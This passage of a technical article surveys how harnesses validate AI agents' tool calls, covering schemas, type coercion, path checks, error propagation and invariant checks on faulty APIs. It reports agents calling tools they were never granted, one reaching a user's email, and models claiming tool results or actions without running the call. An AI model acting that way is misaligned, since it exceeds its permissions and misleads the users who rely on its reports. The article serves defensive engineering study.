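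3. A gateway between agent and tool enforces business rules, such as a ceiling on payments, which staff can change without touching the tool.
4. A separate reasoning service checks logical conditions, for example that a start date comes before an end date.

AWS also describes a common mistake, which is to validate what users type and skip the arguments that the model produces.

The second layer has to be ordinary code, because standard JSON Schema can't compare two arguments or look up a client. Even simple schema rules may not be enforced. The standard treats `format` as an annotation by default, so many validators accept `"before": "soon"` until the developer turns on format checking. A tool could therefore be protected by one provider's strict mode and lose that protection when the firm switches to a model without it.

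### When a validator changes the value

Some validators convert a value of the wrong type instead of rejecting it. If the schema requires a whole number and the call contains the text "2", they replace it with the number 2. Pydantic, a Python library that appears in both Anthropic's and Google's examples, does this by default but has a stricter setting that turns it off. Converting "2" is sensible because the text has only one reading and rejecting it would add another round.

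Other conversions involve a choice. Python's built-in `bool()` turns any non-empty text into true, so if a programmer applies it to `"permanent": "false"`, the tool deletes the bakery's drafts for good. Pydantic converts the word correctly. In JavaScript, `Number("")` gives 0, so an empty answer to "how many copies should I keep?" becomes zero. A client number such as 0042 loses its leading zeros when a program stores it as a number. A lenient date parser may read 03/04/2025 as a date in March or in April.

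Most of these calls would have failed cleanly without the conversion. Instead they run, and the model gets no indication that the tool used a different value from the one it wrote. A safer policy is to convert only when a text has a single possible reading and to reject everything else with an error that names the argument and the expected form. The tool can also include the values it used in its result ("deleted permanently: yes"), so that the model can at least detect the difference and tell the user.

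### A call to a tool the model did not have

A schema describes the arguments of one tool, so it doesn't help when the model calls a tool whose schema the harness never sent. *The Unauthorized Tool Call Problem* (Czapla, 2026) reports such a case in Solveit, a programming environment made by the AI research company answer.ai. In Solveit, any Python function can become a tool once the user grants access. Claude 4.5 called `add_msg`, a function Czapla had not yet given it, and made up the arguments. The call ran and added a new note to the document, and the model reported that it had added the message as requested.

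This happened because the harness sent the model a short list of permitted tools, but when a call came back, it looked up the name among all the functions in the user's session. `add_msg` happened to be one of those functions, and no code checked the name against the short list.

Czapla then reproduced the fault with the newer Claude Opus 4.6 by switching off the safeguard now in answer.ai's library. The model's only tool was `read_url`, which fetches web pages, but the session also contained a harmless dummy function called `read_secret`. When a message told the model it could use `read_secret`, the model called it and the function ran. The model had no schema for this function, so it had to invent the argument's name too, and wrote `secret` in one run and `secret_name` in another. In another demonstration, Claude Sonnet had permission only to list GitHub issues, but it called another function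 on the same server and obtained Czapla's email address.

The behaviour is erratic. Adding an exclamation mark was enough to make Opus refuse, and Czapla writes that models decline such requests virtually all the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the call in about half the attempts, and Gemini and Grok models attempted similar calls in more artificial set-ups. These demonstrations don't establish how often the fault occurs in normal use. The inconsistency is also a problem, because a developer who tries a few prompts may see only refusals and conclude that the restriction works.

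GPT-5.2 behaved differently because OpenAI's constrained decoding only allows tool names that are on the list. When asked to add a message with only `read_url` available, it fetched example.com nine times in a row, until it ran out of calls. Every call was valid, and no error indicated that the needed tool was missing. The model's final response did report that it had not added the message.

So the harness has to check the tool's name as well as its arguments, and the check takes two lines:

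```python
def run_call(call, offered):
    if call.name not in offered:
        return f"Error: no tool named {call.name}"
    return offered[call.name](**call.arguments)
```

Here `offered` contains only the tools that the harness sent to the model with this request. With a similar check in place, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an error, apologised and told the user which tool it did have. OpenAI's sample code also raises an error for an unknown name. Anthropic's strict mode guarantees a valid name, but a harness with a hundred tools can't make them all strict. When Czapla tried 15, the grammar took a minute to compile and the model's replies took twice as long. (Anthropic keeps a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, so the first delay doesn't recur with every request.)

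The name check is also a security measure. Some developers protect private data by not giving tools that can access it to an agent that reads web pages. Czapla points out that this offers little protection if the agent can call a tool it wasn't given.

### Well-formed values from strangers

An argument can be valid and still come from someone who wants to harm the user. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes outsiders who can't talk to an agent but can alter something it will read. They may plant instructions there, or only data, such as a false value for a financial argument. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions won't flag a false bank account number.

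A stranger's account number on a forged invoice passes the schema check. It also passes a simple source check, as the sister's email address did in the previous section. The harness therefore has to track which source a value came from and whether that source can be trusted for payment details. It should accept an account number from the firm's own supplier records but not from an unknown sender's attachment.

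Strings can also be risky because of how the tool uses them. In the schema, `folder` is just text. If the tool pastes that text into a shell command, the shell may treat part of it as a separate command, because certain characters have a special meaning there. Database queries have the same problem. The standard defence is to keep data separate from commands. A program can start another program directly and pass the file name as a separate argument, so that no shell interprets it. For a database, the programmer writes the query with a placeholder and sends the value separately, so the database never reads the value as part of the query.

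Lists of forbidden commands are a poor substitute. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, cites a test of 1,709 such lists from public code. Between 69% and 98.6% of them were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

File paths need a different treatment. A path is a set of directions through a tree of folders, and it can include steps back up the tree or links that lead elsewhere. Its text therefore doesn't show where it ends. A tool should first resolve the path, which means following every step and link to the real location, and only then compare that location with the folder it may touch:

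```python
root = Path("/srv/clients/C-2041").resolve()
target = (root / folder).resolve()
if not target.is_relative_to(root):
    raise ValueError("The folder is outside this client's files")
```

A check that a path stays inside `/srv/clients/C-2041` has to compare the path folder by folder. A plain text comparison would accept `/srv/clients/C-2041-old`, because it begins with the same characters. A schema pattern can forbid `..`, but it can't follow symbolic links, so this check belongs in the tool.

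Even a correct answer can go out of date. After the tool resolves the path but before it deletes the files, another program may replace the folder with a link to somewhere else. Security researchers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. The same gap can cause errors without an attack, as it did when an employee refunded the kettle just before the shop's agent did.

Of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey, only two deal mainly with this gap. Rashidi compares the gap to a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.111, the program could run code from an untrusted project before the user had said whether to trust it. Strictly speaking, nothing changed between check and use, because the code ran before the check.

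In an ordinary program, the gap between checking a path and using it may last a few milliseconds. With an agent, it lasts until the model writes its next call or a person approves one. If the harness checks a deletion before lunch and the accountant approves it after lunch, the tool has to resolve the path again before it deletes anything, and even that leaves a brief gap. On Unix systems, the tool can close that gap for the folder by opening the folder once, checking what it opened, and deleting the files through that open handle instead of looking the folder up by name again.

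## Passing one tool's result to the next tool unchecked

An argument can fit the schema and come from a real source, and still be wrong because the source was wrong. For example, the shop's agent searches with the sister's email address instead of the customer's. The `find_order` tool works properly and returns the sister's order, A-2210, a kettle for $55. The agent then calls `refund` with that number. The call passes a source check because A-2210 appears in a tool result, but the check shows only that the agent copied the number correctly.

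The harness adds right and wrong results to the model's input in the same format, so nothing in the conversation marks the number as doubtful. The agent may then use A-2210 in a note to the warehouse and in its message to the customer. By the time she writes back that no money has arrived, the agent has made several more calls since the mistake.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents answering questions. In the 88 runs where they could measure it, the error that led to the failure typically entered about a fifth of the way through and stayed invisible for most of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated"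 and still reported those gyms as verified.

Claude, not a person, read and labelled the runs behind these figures. The sample also included only failed runs, so it would mostly leave out runs where an agent spotted the contradiction and fixed the error.

### Twenty steps at 98 percent

If every step in a chain of n calls is right with probability p, the steps are independent and no error gets repaired, then the whole chain is right with probability

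P = pⁿ

At 98% per step, 20 steps all succeed about 67% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how long a chain can get before its success rate drops to a chosen level s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

A task has a 50% success rate at about 34 steps if each step is 98% accurate, 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A gain that looks negligible on a single call can therefore make a much longer task feasible.

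The formula is only a rough guide, because the steps in an agent's run affect one another. Sinha and colleagues showed this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes in the history, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters. The exception was Qwen3 models that reason before answering, whose accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong.

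That is good news for newer models, but it doesn't solve the problem of the sister's order. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. By the same measure, an agent that passes A-2210 unchanged through ten calls makes no further errors.

Dependence between steps can also make the formula too pessimistic. Suppose 100 runs of 20 steps contain 40 errors, which is 98% accuracy. The errors spoil about 33 runs if they are scattered at random, but only four if they come ten to a run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the formula should multiply each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. In its tests on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, multiplying the steps' average success rates instead underestimated how often agents finished without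 an error.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found the opposite. As tasks got longer, reliability fell faster than it would have if errors at each step were independent. The paper attributes this to errors being correlated across steps. But if the average error rate per step stays the same, correlated errors are concentrated in fewer runs, so more runs finish without any. An error rate that rises with task length therefore seems a more likely explanation.

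The formula also leaves out the chance that an agent repairs an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate the importance of repair with invented numbers. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent also has a 25% chance at each step of finding and removing an existing error, about 60% survive. So whether a long run survives depends heavily on how often the agent notices that a result is wrong.

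### One wrong argument in the first call

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested this with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. Each model did the same task twice. In one run, a program replaced one argument in the first tool call with a wrong value that still fitted the schema. For example, it changed London to Manchester, moved a date by 180 days, or replaced one patient's identifier with another's. The tool ran with the new value, and the agent received the result and continued.

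The program made the swap after the model had written the call, so the model could not reject the bad argument. The experiment therefore measures whether agents notice a wrong result and repeat the call. It can't show whether they would have refused to send the wrong value.

Across 1,085 pairs of runs on seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Of the 516 tasks that agents solved without the swap, 286 went wrong with it. (Another 47 went the other way, presumably because an agent's behaviour varies between runs.)

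| Model | Errors without the swap | Errors with the swap | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 53.1% | 89.1% | 36.0 |
| o3-mini (35 pairs) | 22.9% | 57.1% | 34.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 42.3% | 75.4% | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7% | 62.3% | 32.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.7% | 58.3% | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.9% | 69.7% | 2.9 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 94.9% | 95.4% | 0.6 |

Gemini-2.0-Flash and GPT-4o-mini look robust only because they often didn't get a tool result at all. In the runs with the swap, Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 165 of 175, and GPT-4o-mini ran none in 95.

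In 376 pairs, the run with the swap made at least one call and no call failed the tool's validation. The error rate in these pairs rose 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. This increase is closer to the harm a wrong argument does once it takes effect. However, Gurram selected these pairs by what happened after the swap, so the increase describes a subset and isn't a clean causal estimate.

In 157 of the 286 tasks that went wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the right value. In 135 of these, the final answer also contained values that the correct result did not support. The remaining 22 count as errors only because the scoring fails any run that never makes the correct call. In another 39 tasks, the agent refused to answer, which usually does less harm than a wrong answer.

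An agent can notice such a swap only if the result reveals it. A weather report headed "Manchester" should alert a model that asked about London, but a temperature with no city name would not. The call also succeeds, so there is no error message to warn the model. Gurram also tried a simple monitor that stops a run after repeated tool errors. It fired on 3.2% of runs with a swapped argument and on 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one.

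### The same runs under four scoring methods

Gurram scored the 1,085 pairs in four ways and got very different results. The table shows how many points the error rate rose after the swap.

| Scoring method | All pairs | Pairs where the altered call ran cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| Program that checks calls and results | +22.0 | +44.7 |
| Panel of three model judges | +2.5 | +9.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini as the only judge | +4.6 | +13.6 |
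| Word matching | −3.2 | −9.6 |

The judges and the word-matching rule compared each answer with a reference text that described the task but didn't give the solution. One reference text was "Weather analysis for Mumbai". A judge with only that text can't tell whether the temperature in the answer is Mumbai's. The panel marked about two thirds of the answers wrong even without the swap, which left little room for the swap to make a difference. Word matching did even worse, because an answer about the wrong city can share words with the reference.

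The checking program doesn't need reference texts because the simulated tools, except the shared calendar, always give the same result for the same arguments. The program can therefore work out what the correct call would have returned. It then checks which tools ran, with which arguments, what they changed and whether the values in the answer match. Three people also labelled a sample of runs, using the same vague references as the judges. The program's verdict differed from their majority on 18 of 85 runs, and the correct tool results supported the program in 16 of these and the people in none. Gurram developed the program while looking at some of the same data, so this comparison isn't a fully independent test.

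The scoring method also affects which models score well. On the same 306 runs without a swap, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% by word matching and 5.6% by the checking program, mostly because it reported weather and appointments without calling any tool. An earlier version of the study, since withdrawn in part, reported that this model rejected 95% of the bad arguments. Across 13 models, the share of runs in which the model reported a tool result without calling any tool ranged from zero to 42.5%.

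The harness caused much of this. When a reply contained both a tool call and a final answer, the harness delivered the answer without running the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which the proprietary models ran no tool. The harness also gave models the tools' names without their schemas. When Gurram added the schemas, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in ordinary runs rose from 28% to 55%. With a better harness and current models, the effect of the swap could be much smaller or larger than 22 points.

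### Doubting a result and using it anyway

An agent that passes on a wrong result may have overlooked the problem, or it may have seen it and carried on. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, looked for signs of both in 14 models. The models had a web search, a second model that summarised documents for them, and a program that ran code to do arithmetic. The researchers replaced the key facts or numbers in the results with wrong ones. (Xiong and colleagues, by contrast, had mainly altered the format of tool results.)

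| Tool | Wrong content used in the answer | Same, for items the model got right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by a second model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code for arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The second column matters more because it is usually sensible for a model to use a search result over its own memory, especially for facts that change. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II after reading altered search results. Four newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, took a smaller version of the search test. They used the wrong content about half the time overall, and in 33% to 40% of cases where they had known the answer.

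When two Qwen reasoning models gave a wrong arithmetic result as their answer, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and contained the correct number in 73% and 64%. The GPT models mentioned conflicts far less often, but OpenAI provides only summaries of their reasoning. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the answers that used wrong search or arithmetic results included a warning to the user.

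The source of the result also seems to matter. Six models used an incorrect arithmetic result in 40% of cases when it came from the code tool, but in 2% when the user supplied the same output. The tool's apparent authority may not fully explain the gap, because the two set-ups differ in other ways, including whether the model can call a tool at all.

Wrong results do the most damage when one tool depends on another. In 54 tasks, six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. They solved more than 98% of the tasks when the tools returned correct results, but between 20% and 26% when both returned wrong ones. In the single-tool tests, telling models to verify conflicting results with further calls helped only a little. It cut the use of wrong content from 75% to 70% for search and from 40% to 30% for arithmetic.

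### Do stronger models trust tools more?

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, reported that small Qwen2.5 models pass on a tool's result unchecked. The agent had to assign research papers to one of 40 subjects. Its tool was a graph neural network, a model that predicts a paper's subject partly from the papers linked to it by citations. The agent's answer matched the tool's prediction in 60% of cases with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 97% with 3 billion and 98% with 7 billion.

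Much of this trust was reasonable, because the largest model on its own was right less often than the tool in every group of papers that Wang and Vemuri examined. The model's frequent failure to check the prediction looks worse. The agent could also request a score that signals when the prediction is likely to be wrong, but in 83% of cases the largest model made a single call, read the prediction and never requested the score.

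The pattern doesn't carry over well to other models. Two other 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and OLMo-2, agreed with the tool only 53% and 60% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally used less of the wrong content, although GPT-OSS-120B did slightly worse on arithmetic than the 20-billion-parameter version. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), a test of mathematical agents, corrupted tool results lowered accuracy from 100% to 72% for Claude Haiku and to 82% for the more capable Claude Sonnet. With fewer than 30 corrupted problems per model, the difference between Haiku and Sonnet could be chance. Overall, more capable agents aren't reliably more or less likely to trust tool results.

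### Services that ignore part of a request

Researchers planted the wrong results in the experiments so far, but ordinary web services also return wrong results. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research APIs (web services that programs can call) with requests containing plausible mistakes. Eleven answered at least one of these requests with a normal-looking but wrong result.

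The most common fault was a filter with a slightly wrong name. Ten services ignored the misnamed filter and counted every record. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned 2,921,148 records, 691 times as many as the 4,225 that the correct filter gives. Other services ignored a mistyped date or returned fewer records than requested. These are silent failures because the service reports success in every case.

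Dip and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentOrchBench, to measure how agents respond to faulty tool results. Each of its 36 counting tasks asks how many of 400 catalogue records match two or three conditions, such as tumour samples that passed quality control. The catalogue returns only a number, so the agent can't inspect the records. In the faulty runs, the server makes a mistake such as dropping a condition, treating "and" as "or", or capping the total, and repeats it if the agent asks again. Seven open models reported a wrong count in 74% of these runs, and three versions of GPT-5.6 did so in 59% to 89%.

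### Checking a count without knowing the answer

The harness doesn't know the right count, but it can test whether several counts fit together. Every tumour sample either passed quality control or did not, so these two groups must add up to all tumour samples:

N(tumour and passed) + N(tumour and not passed) = N(tumour)

Suppose the catalogue contains 120 tumour samples and 90 of them passed. A working service returns 90 for those that passed and 30 for the rest, which add up to 120. A service that ignores the second condition returns 120 both times, for a total of 240. A relation that holds for every correct service, such as the two counts adding up to the number of tumour samples, is called an invariant. The harness can test this one with two extra queries for each condition.

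If a service can't search for "not passed", the harness can change the filter's value instead. If searches for human genes and mouse genes return the same count, the service has probably ignored the species filter. This test caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names in the public APIs. When the service returns a list, the harness can check that every record meets the conditions.

For the seven open models, the table compares several ways the harness can respond to a failed test.

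| Protection | Wrong answers when the service is faulty | Correct answers when it works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| A model judge advises, without the extra queries | 71.7% | 80.7% |
| The harness warns the agent of a failed test | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| The same warning, and the agent may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| The harness withholds the count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

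The judge in the second row fails because a wrong count on its own looks like any other count. The warning fails because agents often mentioned it and stated lower confidence but still reported the number, which resembles what Yang and colleagues saw. Allowing agents to give no number greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but the rate still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. When the harness withheld the count, open models gave wrong answers in at most 4% of runs, and the three GPT-5.6 models in at most 1.4%.

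Leaving the test to the model works less well. When told to run the test themselves, the GPT-5.6 models gave wrong counts in only 4.5% of faulty runs. But their accuracy on a working service fell from 92% to 20%, apparently because they mostly declined to answer.

### What the invariant check costs and misses

The check can withhold a wrong count but doesn't supply the right one. In the faulty runs, the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and nearly all the other answers became "cannot be determined". The check works best on the faults it was designed for. On six new kinds of fault, tested without a model, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. Some of these faults kept the counts consistent, so they still added up and the harness released the wrong number.

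The check can also raise false alarms. Samples with no quality-control entry may count as neither passed nor not passed, in which case the two counts don't add up to the total even though the service works. The harness then needs a third query to count those samples, and Dip and colleagues' version doesn't make one.

On nine of the public APIs, the researchers gave agents documentation with one filter name slightly wrong. The full set of checks cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. Almost all of the improvement came from a much simpler rule, which rejects any parameter that isn't on the service's published list and left 21.0% of answers wrong when used alone. The rule works like `additionalProperties: false` in a schema, but the harness enforces it because the service does not. It also makes the call fail explicitly, so the agent can look up the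 right name and try again.

The parameter rule doesn't help when a parameter's name is right but its value is wrong. Dip and colleagues changed the documentation of iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, to show dates as day, month and year. The service ignores dates in that format. With only the parameter rule, every answer was wrong. Changing the filter's value and comparing the counts reduced wrong answers to 20%, mostly because the agents then gave no number.

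All these tests rely on being able to repeat a call without changing anything, which works for a count but not for a refund. In a separate benchmark that includes bookings, payments and messages, Dip and colleagues tried a harness that sent every call twice. It repeated such actions an average of 2.36 times per run.

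## Combining tools and helper functions in code

When an agent calls tools one at a time, the model sees each result before making the next call. It can notice a wrong city or a second order, though it often continues anyway. In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a script that calls several tools, and the harness runs the whole script. Results pass between tools as variables, and the model sees only what the script prints. The model therefore has to write any checks on intermediate values into the script before it has seen the data.

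### A refund script without and with checks

For the customer with the cracked kettle, a model could write this:

```python
orders = find_order(email="customer@example.com")
order = orders[0]
refund(order_id=order["id"], amount=order["price"])
print("Refund sent")
```

The script takes the first order in the list. If the shop lists the newest order first and the toaster is newer, the script refunds the customer $65 for the toaster and returns only "Refund sent", which doesn't show the model that there were two orders. With separate calls, the model would have received both orders before choosing one.

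The next version has checks. It assumes that each order also has a status, such as "paid" or "refunded".

```python
orders = find_order(email="customer@example.com")
kettles = [o for o in orders if "kettle" in o["item"].lower()]
if len(kettles) != 1:
    print("Stopped: expected one kettle", orders)
elif kettles[0]["status"] != "paid":
    print("Stopped: cannot refund this order", kettles[0])
else:
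    order = kettles[0]
    result = refund(order_id=order["id"], amount=order["price"])
    print("Refunded:", order, result)
```

This script issues a refund only if it finds exactly one kettle and nobody has refunded it yet. Otherwise it prints the records and stops, so the model can read them and decide what to do next.

Searching for the word "kettle" is crude, but most of its mistakes do little harm. If the catalogue lists the product as an "electric jug", the script stops and the agent loses one round. A problem that the model didn't anticipate is worse. For example, the order may have a note that the shop has already sent a replacement. A model that reads the record between two calls may well notice the note, but the script checks only the item and the status. The agent can avoid this by using a script only for the lookup, then reading the output before it makes a destructive call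 such as the refund.

### Which checks get easier and which get harder

Scripts do prevent some errors. The script passes the order number from one tool to the next in a variable, so the model can't change A-1042 to A-1024 between calls. The state check also runs milliseconds before the refund, so an employee has much less time to refund the kettle in between.

A loop can also apply the same check to every record, however many there are. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 to make many independent calls in one reply. It made all of them in tasks with up to 70 calls, but with 72 it got only 75% of the tasks right, and with 100 none. With a script, it made every call even at 100. (GPT-5.6-Sol managed 100 calls without a script.)

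Scripts make checking harder for the harness, however, because the argument of `refund` is the expression `order["id"]`, not an order number, until the script runs. A source check on the script's text can't look for the number, and a person approving the script can't see which order it will refund. The harness has to intercept the call while the script is running, when the expression has a value.

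*Beyond Static Endpoints* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolPro, a system that intercepts calls. A script can reach outside services only through one function, and it must label each call as a read or a write. A harness built this way could pause at every write and show a person the actual order number and amount. ToolPro instead uses interception to make scripts safe to run again.

### Running a script again after an error

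Suppose a script refunds a customer for a kettle, then crashes on the next line because of a misspelt variable. The model corrects the spelling and runs the script again from the top. If the script has no state check and the tool doesn't reject a second refund, the shop pays twice. If the model had made separate calls, it would have had to repeat only the step that failed.

ToolPro logs each write that a script completes. When a repaired script reaches a write with the same tool and arguments as one in the log, the system returns the stored result instead of sending the call again. It always repeats reads, since they change nothing. If the repair has altered the arguments or order of writes that already happened, the system stops using the log and goes back to separate calls. In 15 test runs without the log, it went back to separate calls three times, compared with none when the log was on.

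The log covers only completed calls, so if a payment goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, a rerun could still pay twice unless the shop's tool recognises the repeat. The checked refund script has some protection because it would find the status "refunded" and stop. The model would then have to work out from the printed record that the first attempt had succeeded.

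The main reason to use scripts is speed. Liu and colleagues estimate the time a script saves as

saving = (N − 1) × (r + d) − b

Here N is the number of calls, r is the round-trip time for a message to the service, d is the time the model needs to decide on the next call, and b is the time needed to write, compile and repair the script. With invented values of 2 seconds for r + d and 6 seconds for b, a script with ten calls saves 12 seconds, but one with two calls, like the refund, takes 4 seconds longer than separate calls. ToolPro uses this formula to choose between a script and separate calls.

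The formula doesn't account for what the model might have noticed between calls. This did no visible harm in the tests. In three demanding workflows with branches and several writes, ToolPro cut the average time from 30 to 18 seconds and raised the share of correct results from 60% to 93%. But when a workflow includes two or three irreversible payments among many lookups, a slower choice may be safer.

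### Scripts and single calls on the same tasks

Patel and colleagues compared ordinary JSON calls with Python scripts that called functions with the same names and parameters. They tested 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026 on 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. A task counted as solved if the model's output included every required call with the right arguments.

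Scripts did at least as well as JSON calls for 11 of the 14 models. The table shows eight of them, with separate columns for a smaller test of 52 tasks where each call depends on the one before.

| Model | All tasks, JSON | All tasks, script | Chains, JSON | Chains, script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9% | 85.8% | 88.5% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% | 80.8% | 94.2% |
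| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% | 80.8% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% | 98.1% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 81.9% | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% | 98.1% | 96.2% |

The average over all 14 models was slightly lower for scripts, at 77.0% compared with 78.6%, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini lost between 20 and 27 points. These three models often wrote the characters `\n` where the script needed a line break, so Python could not run it. In ordinary use, the script would fail before doing anything and could be corrected and rerun, but the test allowed only one run.

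On the chain tasks, scripts helped six models, hurt seven and made no difference to one. These scores are very weak evidence of whether models check what one tool returns before they pass it to the next, because the tools are stubs that just return their own arguments.

In one published example, the model has to find the circumference of a circle with radius 7 and then the perimeter of a square whose side equals that circumference. The circumference tool returns only the radius it received. The model's script calls the tool, ignores the result, computes 2 × π × 7 itself and passes 43.98 to the perimeter tool. The scoring program counts the task as solved because both calls have correct arguments. A more careful script would stop when the first result contained no circumference, and it would fail because it never made the second call.

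Filling in the value this way is harmless for a circle, because the model knows the formula, but it can't calculate a customer's order number. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to settings where one tool's result affects the next call, as it does in a refund. They do show that most current models can write correct arguments in Python about as well as in JSON.

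### A helper that relies on its callers

In longer scripts, models move repeated steps into helper functions, which other code calls to do part of a task. Meyer's question about contracts, whether a function or its caller should check the inputs, applies to each helper.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Model Checking*, discuss a helper adapted from VibeOS, a software project generated by AI. The function, `read_u32`, reads four neighbouring bytes from memory and combines them into one number. It is equivalent to this C code:

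```c
uint32_t read_u32(const uint8_t *p) {
    return p[0] + 256u * p[1] + 65536u * p[2] + 16777216u * p[3];
}
```

The argument `p` is the address of the first byte. The function doesn't check that four bytes are available there, and it can't with only this argument, because an address in C doesn't include the length of the data. If only three bytes are left, `p[3]` reads whatever comes next in memory or crashes the program.

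The callers therefore have to check the input. Sun and colleagues' example reads a data packet, and the callers they wrote for it refuse any packet shorter than 8 bytes. The callers then read how many numbers the packet should contain and check that it has at least 8 bytes plus 4 for each number, so a packet with three numbers needs 20 bytes.

Even this check is easy to get wrong. A packet with a declared count of 1,073,741,824 numbers would need 4,294,967,296 bytes, one more than the largest unsigned 32-bit value. If the program did the multiplication in 32 bits, the product would wrap around to zero and an 8-byte packet would pass the check. The example avoids this by calculating in 64 bits.

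The program works because all the callers in the example check correctly, but a new caller might not. Sun and colleagues report the same pattern across many AI-written programs, where small helpers for reading and writing bytes leave out the length check and every existing caller happens to stay within bounds. Calling such a helper from outside with a buffer that is too short triggers the fault.

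By Meyer's rules, a helper may leave the check to its callers as long as its contract tells them so. `read_u32` has no written contract. Sun and colleagues built a system, BMC-Agent, that reconstructs one:

1. A language model reads the function and its callers and proposes the precondition `p != NULL`, meaning that there is an address at all.
2. A model checker, a program that searches systematically for inputs that break a function, finds a valid address with fewer than four readable bytes.
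3. The system looks for an existing caller that could pass such an address. There is none, so it treats the problem as a gap in the precondition and not as an active bug.
4. The model tightens the precondition to require four readable bytes starting at `p`.
5. The model checker finds no further violation within its search limits. From then on, the system requires every caller to meet the new precondition.

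The model's first proposal is much like a schema check, since it tests only that the argument is present.

### How well models state preconditions

Richter and Wehrheim (2025) measured how often a model's first proposal is too weak, which the `read_u32` example doesn't show. In *Beyond Postconditions*, they gave three models (GPT-5 Chat, GPT-4o and CodeQwen 2.5) the name, parameters and description of 164 short Python functions, without the code, and had them write ten contracts for each function.

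When the researchers asked only for a postcondition, 76–82% of the contracts accepted inputs that the function was not meant to handle. When they also asked for preconditions, the share fell to 10–12%.

One of the functions returns the largest prime factor of a number n, assuming n is greater than 1 and not prime. A model that was asked only for a postcondition required the result to be a prime that divides n, but placed no limit on n. A verification tool then tried n = 1 and reported a bug in a correct function.

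Leaving out preconditions that nobody asked for isn't a mistake, so the high figures don't measure carelessness. The low figures are more informative because they suggest that models can state most preconditions of a simple, well-described function, and that developers should ask for them explicitly. But many real helpers, including `read_u32`, have no description.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with 189 tasks in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. In the paper's example, a function removes the element at position k from a list. Positions start at 0, so a five-element list has positions 0 to 4.

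| Precondition for a list of five | k = 4 (the last element) | k = 5 (no such element) |
|---|---|---|
| k < 5, correct | Accepts | Refuses |
| k < 4, too strict | Refuses a valid request | Refuses |
| k < 6, too weak | Accepts | Accepts an invalid request |

A precondition that is too strict causes a clean failure, which somebody will probably notice and report, while one that is too weak may cause no error until much later.

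The best model in the test, OpenAI's o3, wrote a fully correct contract on its first try in 52.3% of tasks. That figure covers preconditions and postconditions together, and models did noticeably better on preconditions. Unfamiliar syntax also lowered the scores. O4-mini, a similar model, wrote contracts that did not compile about 24% of the time, and these counted as failures. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

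Ye and colleagues also found that giving models a correct contract improved the code they wrote, but giving them finished code did not reliably improve the contracts they wrote. This is a reason to have a model write a helper function's precondition before the function itself.

### Helpers that hide errors

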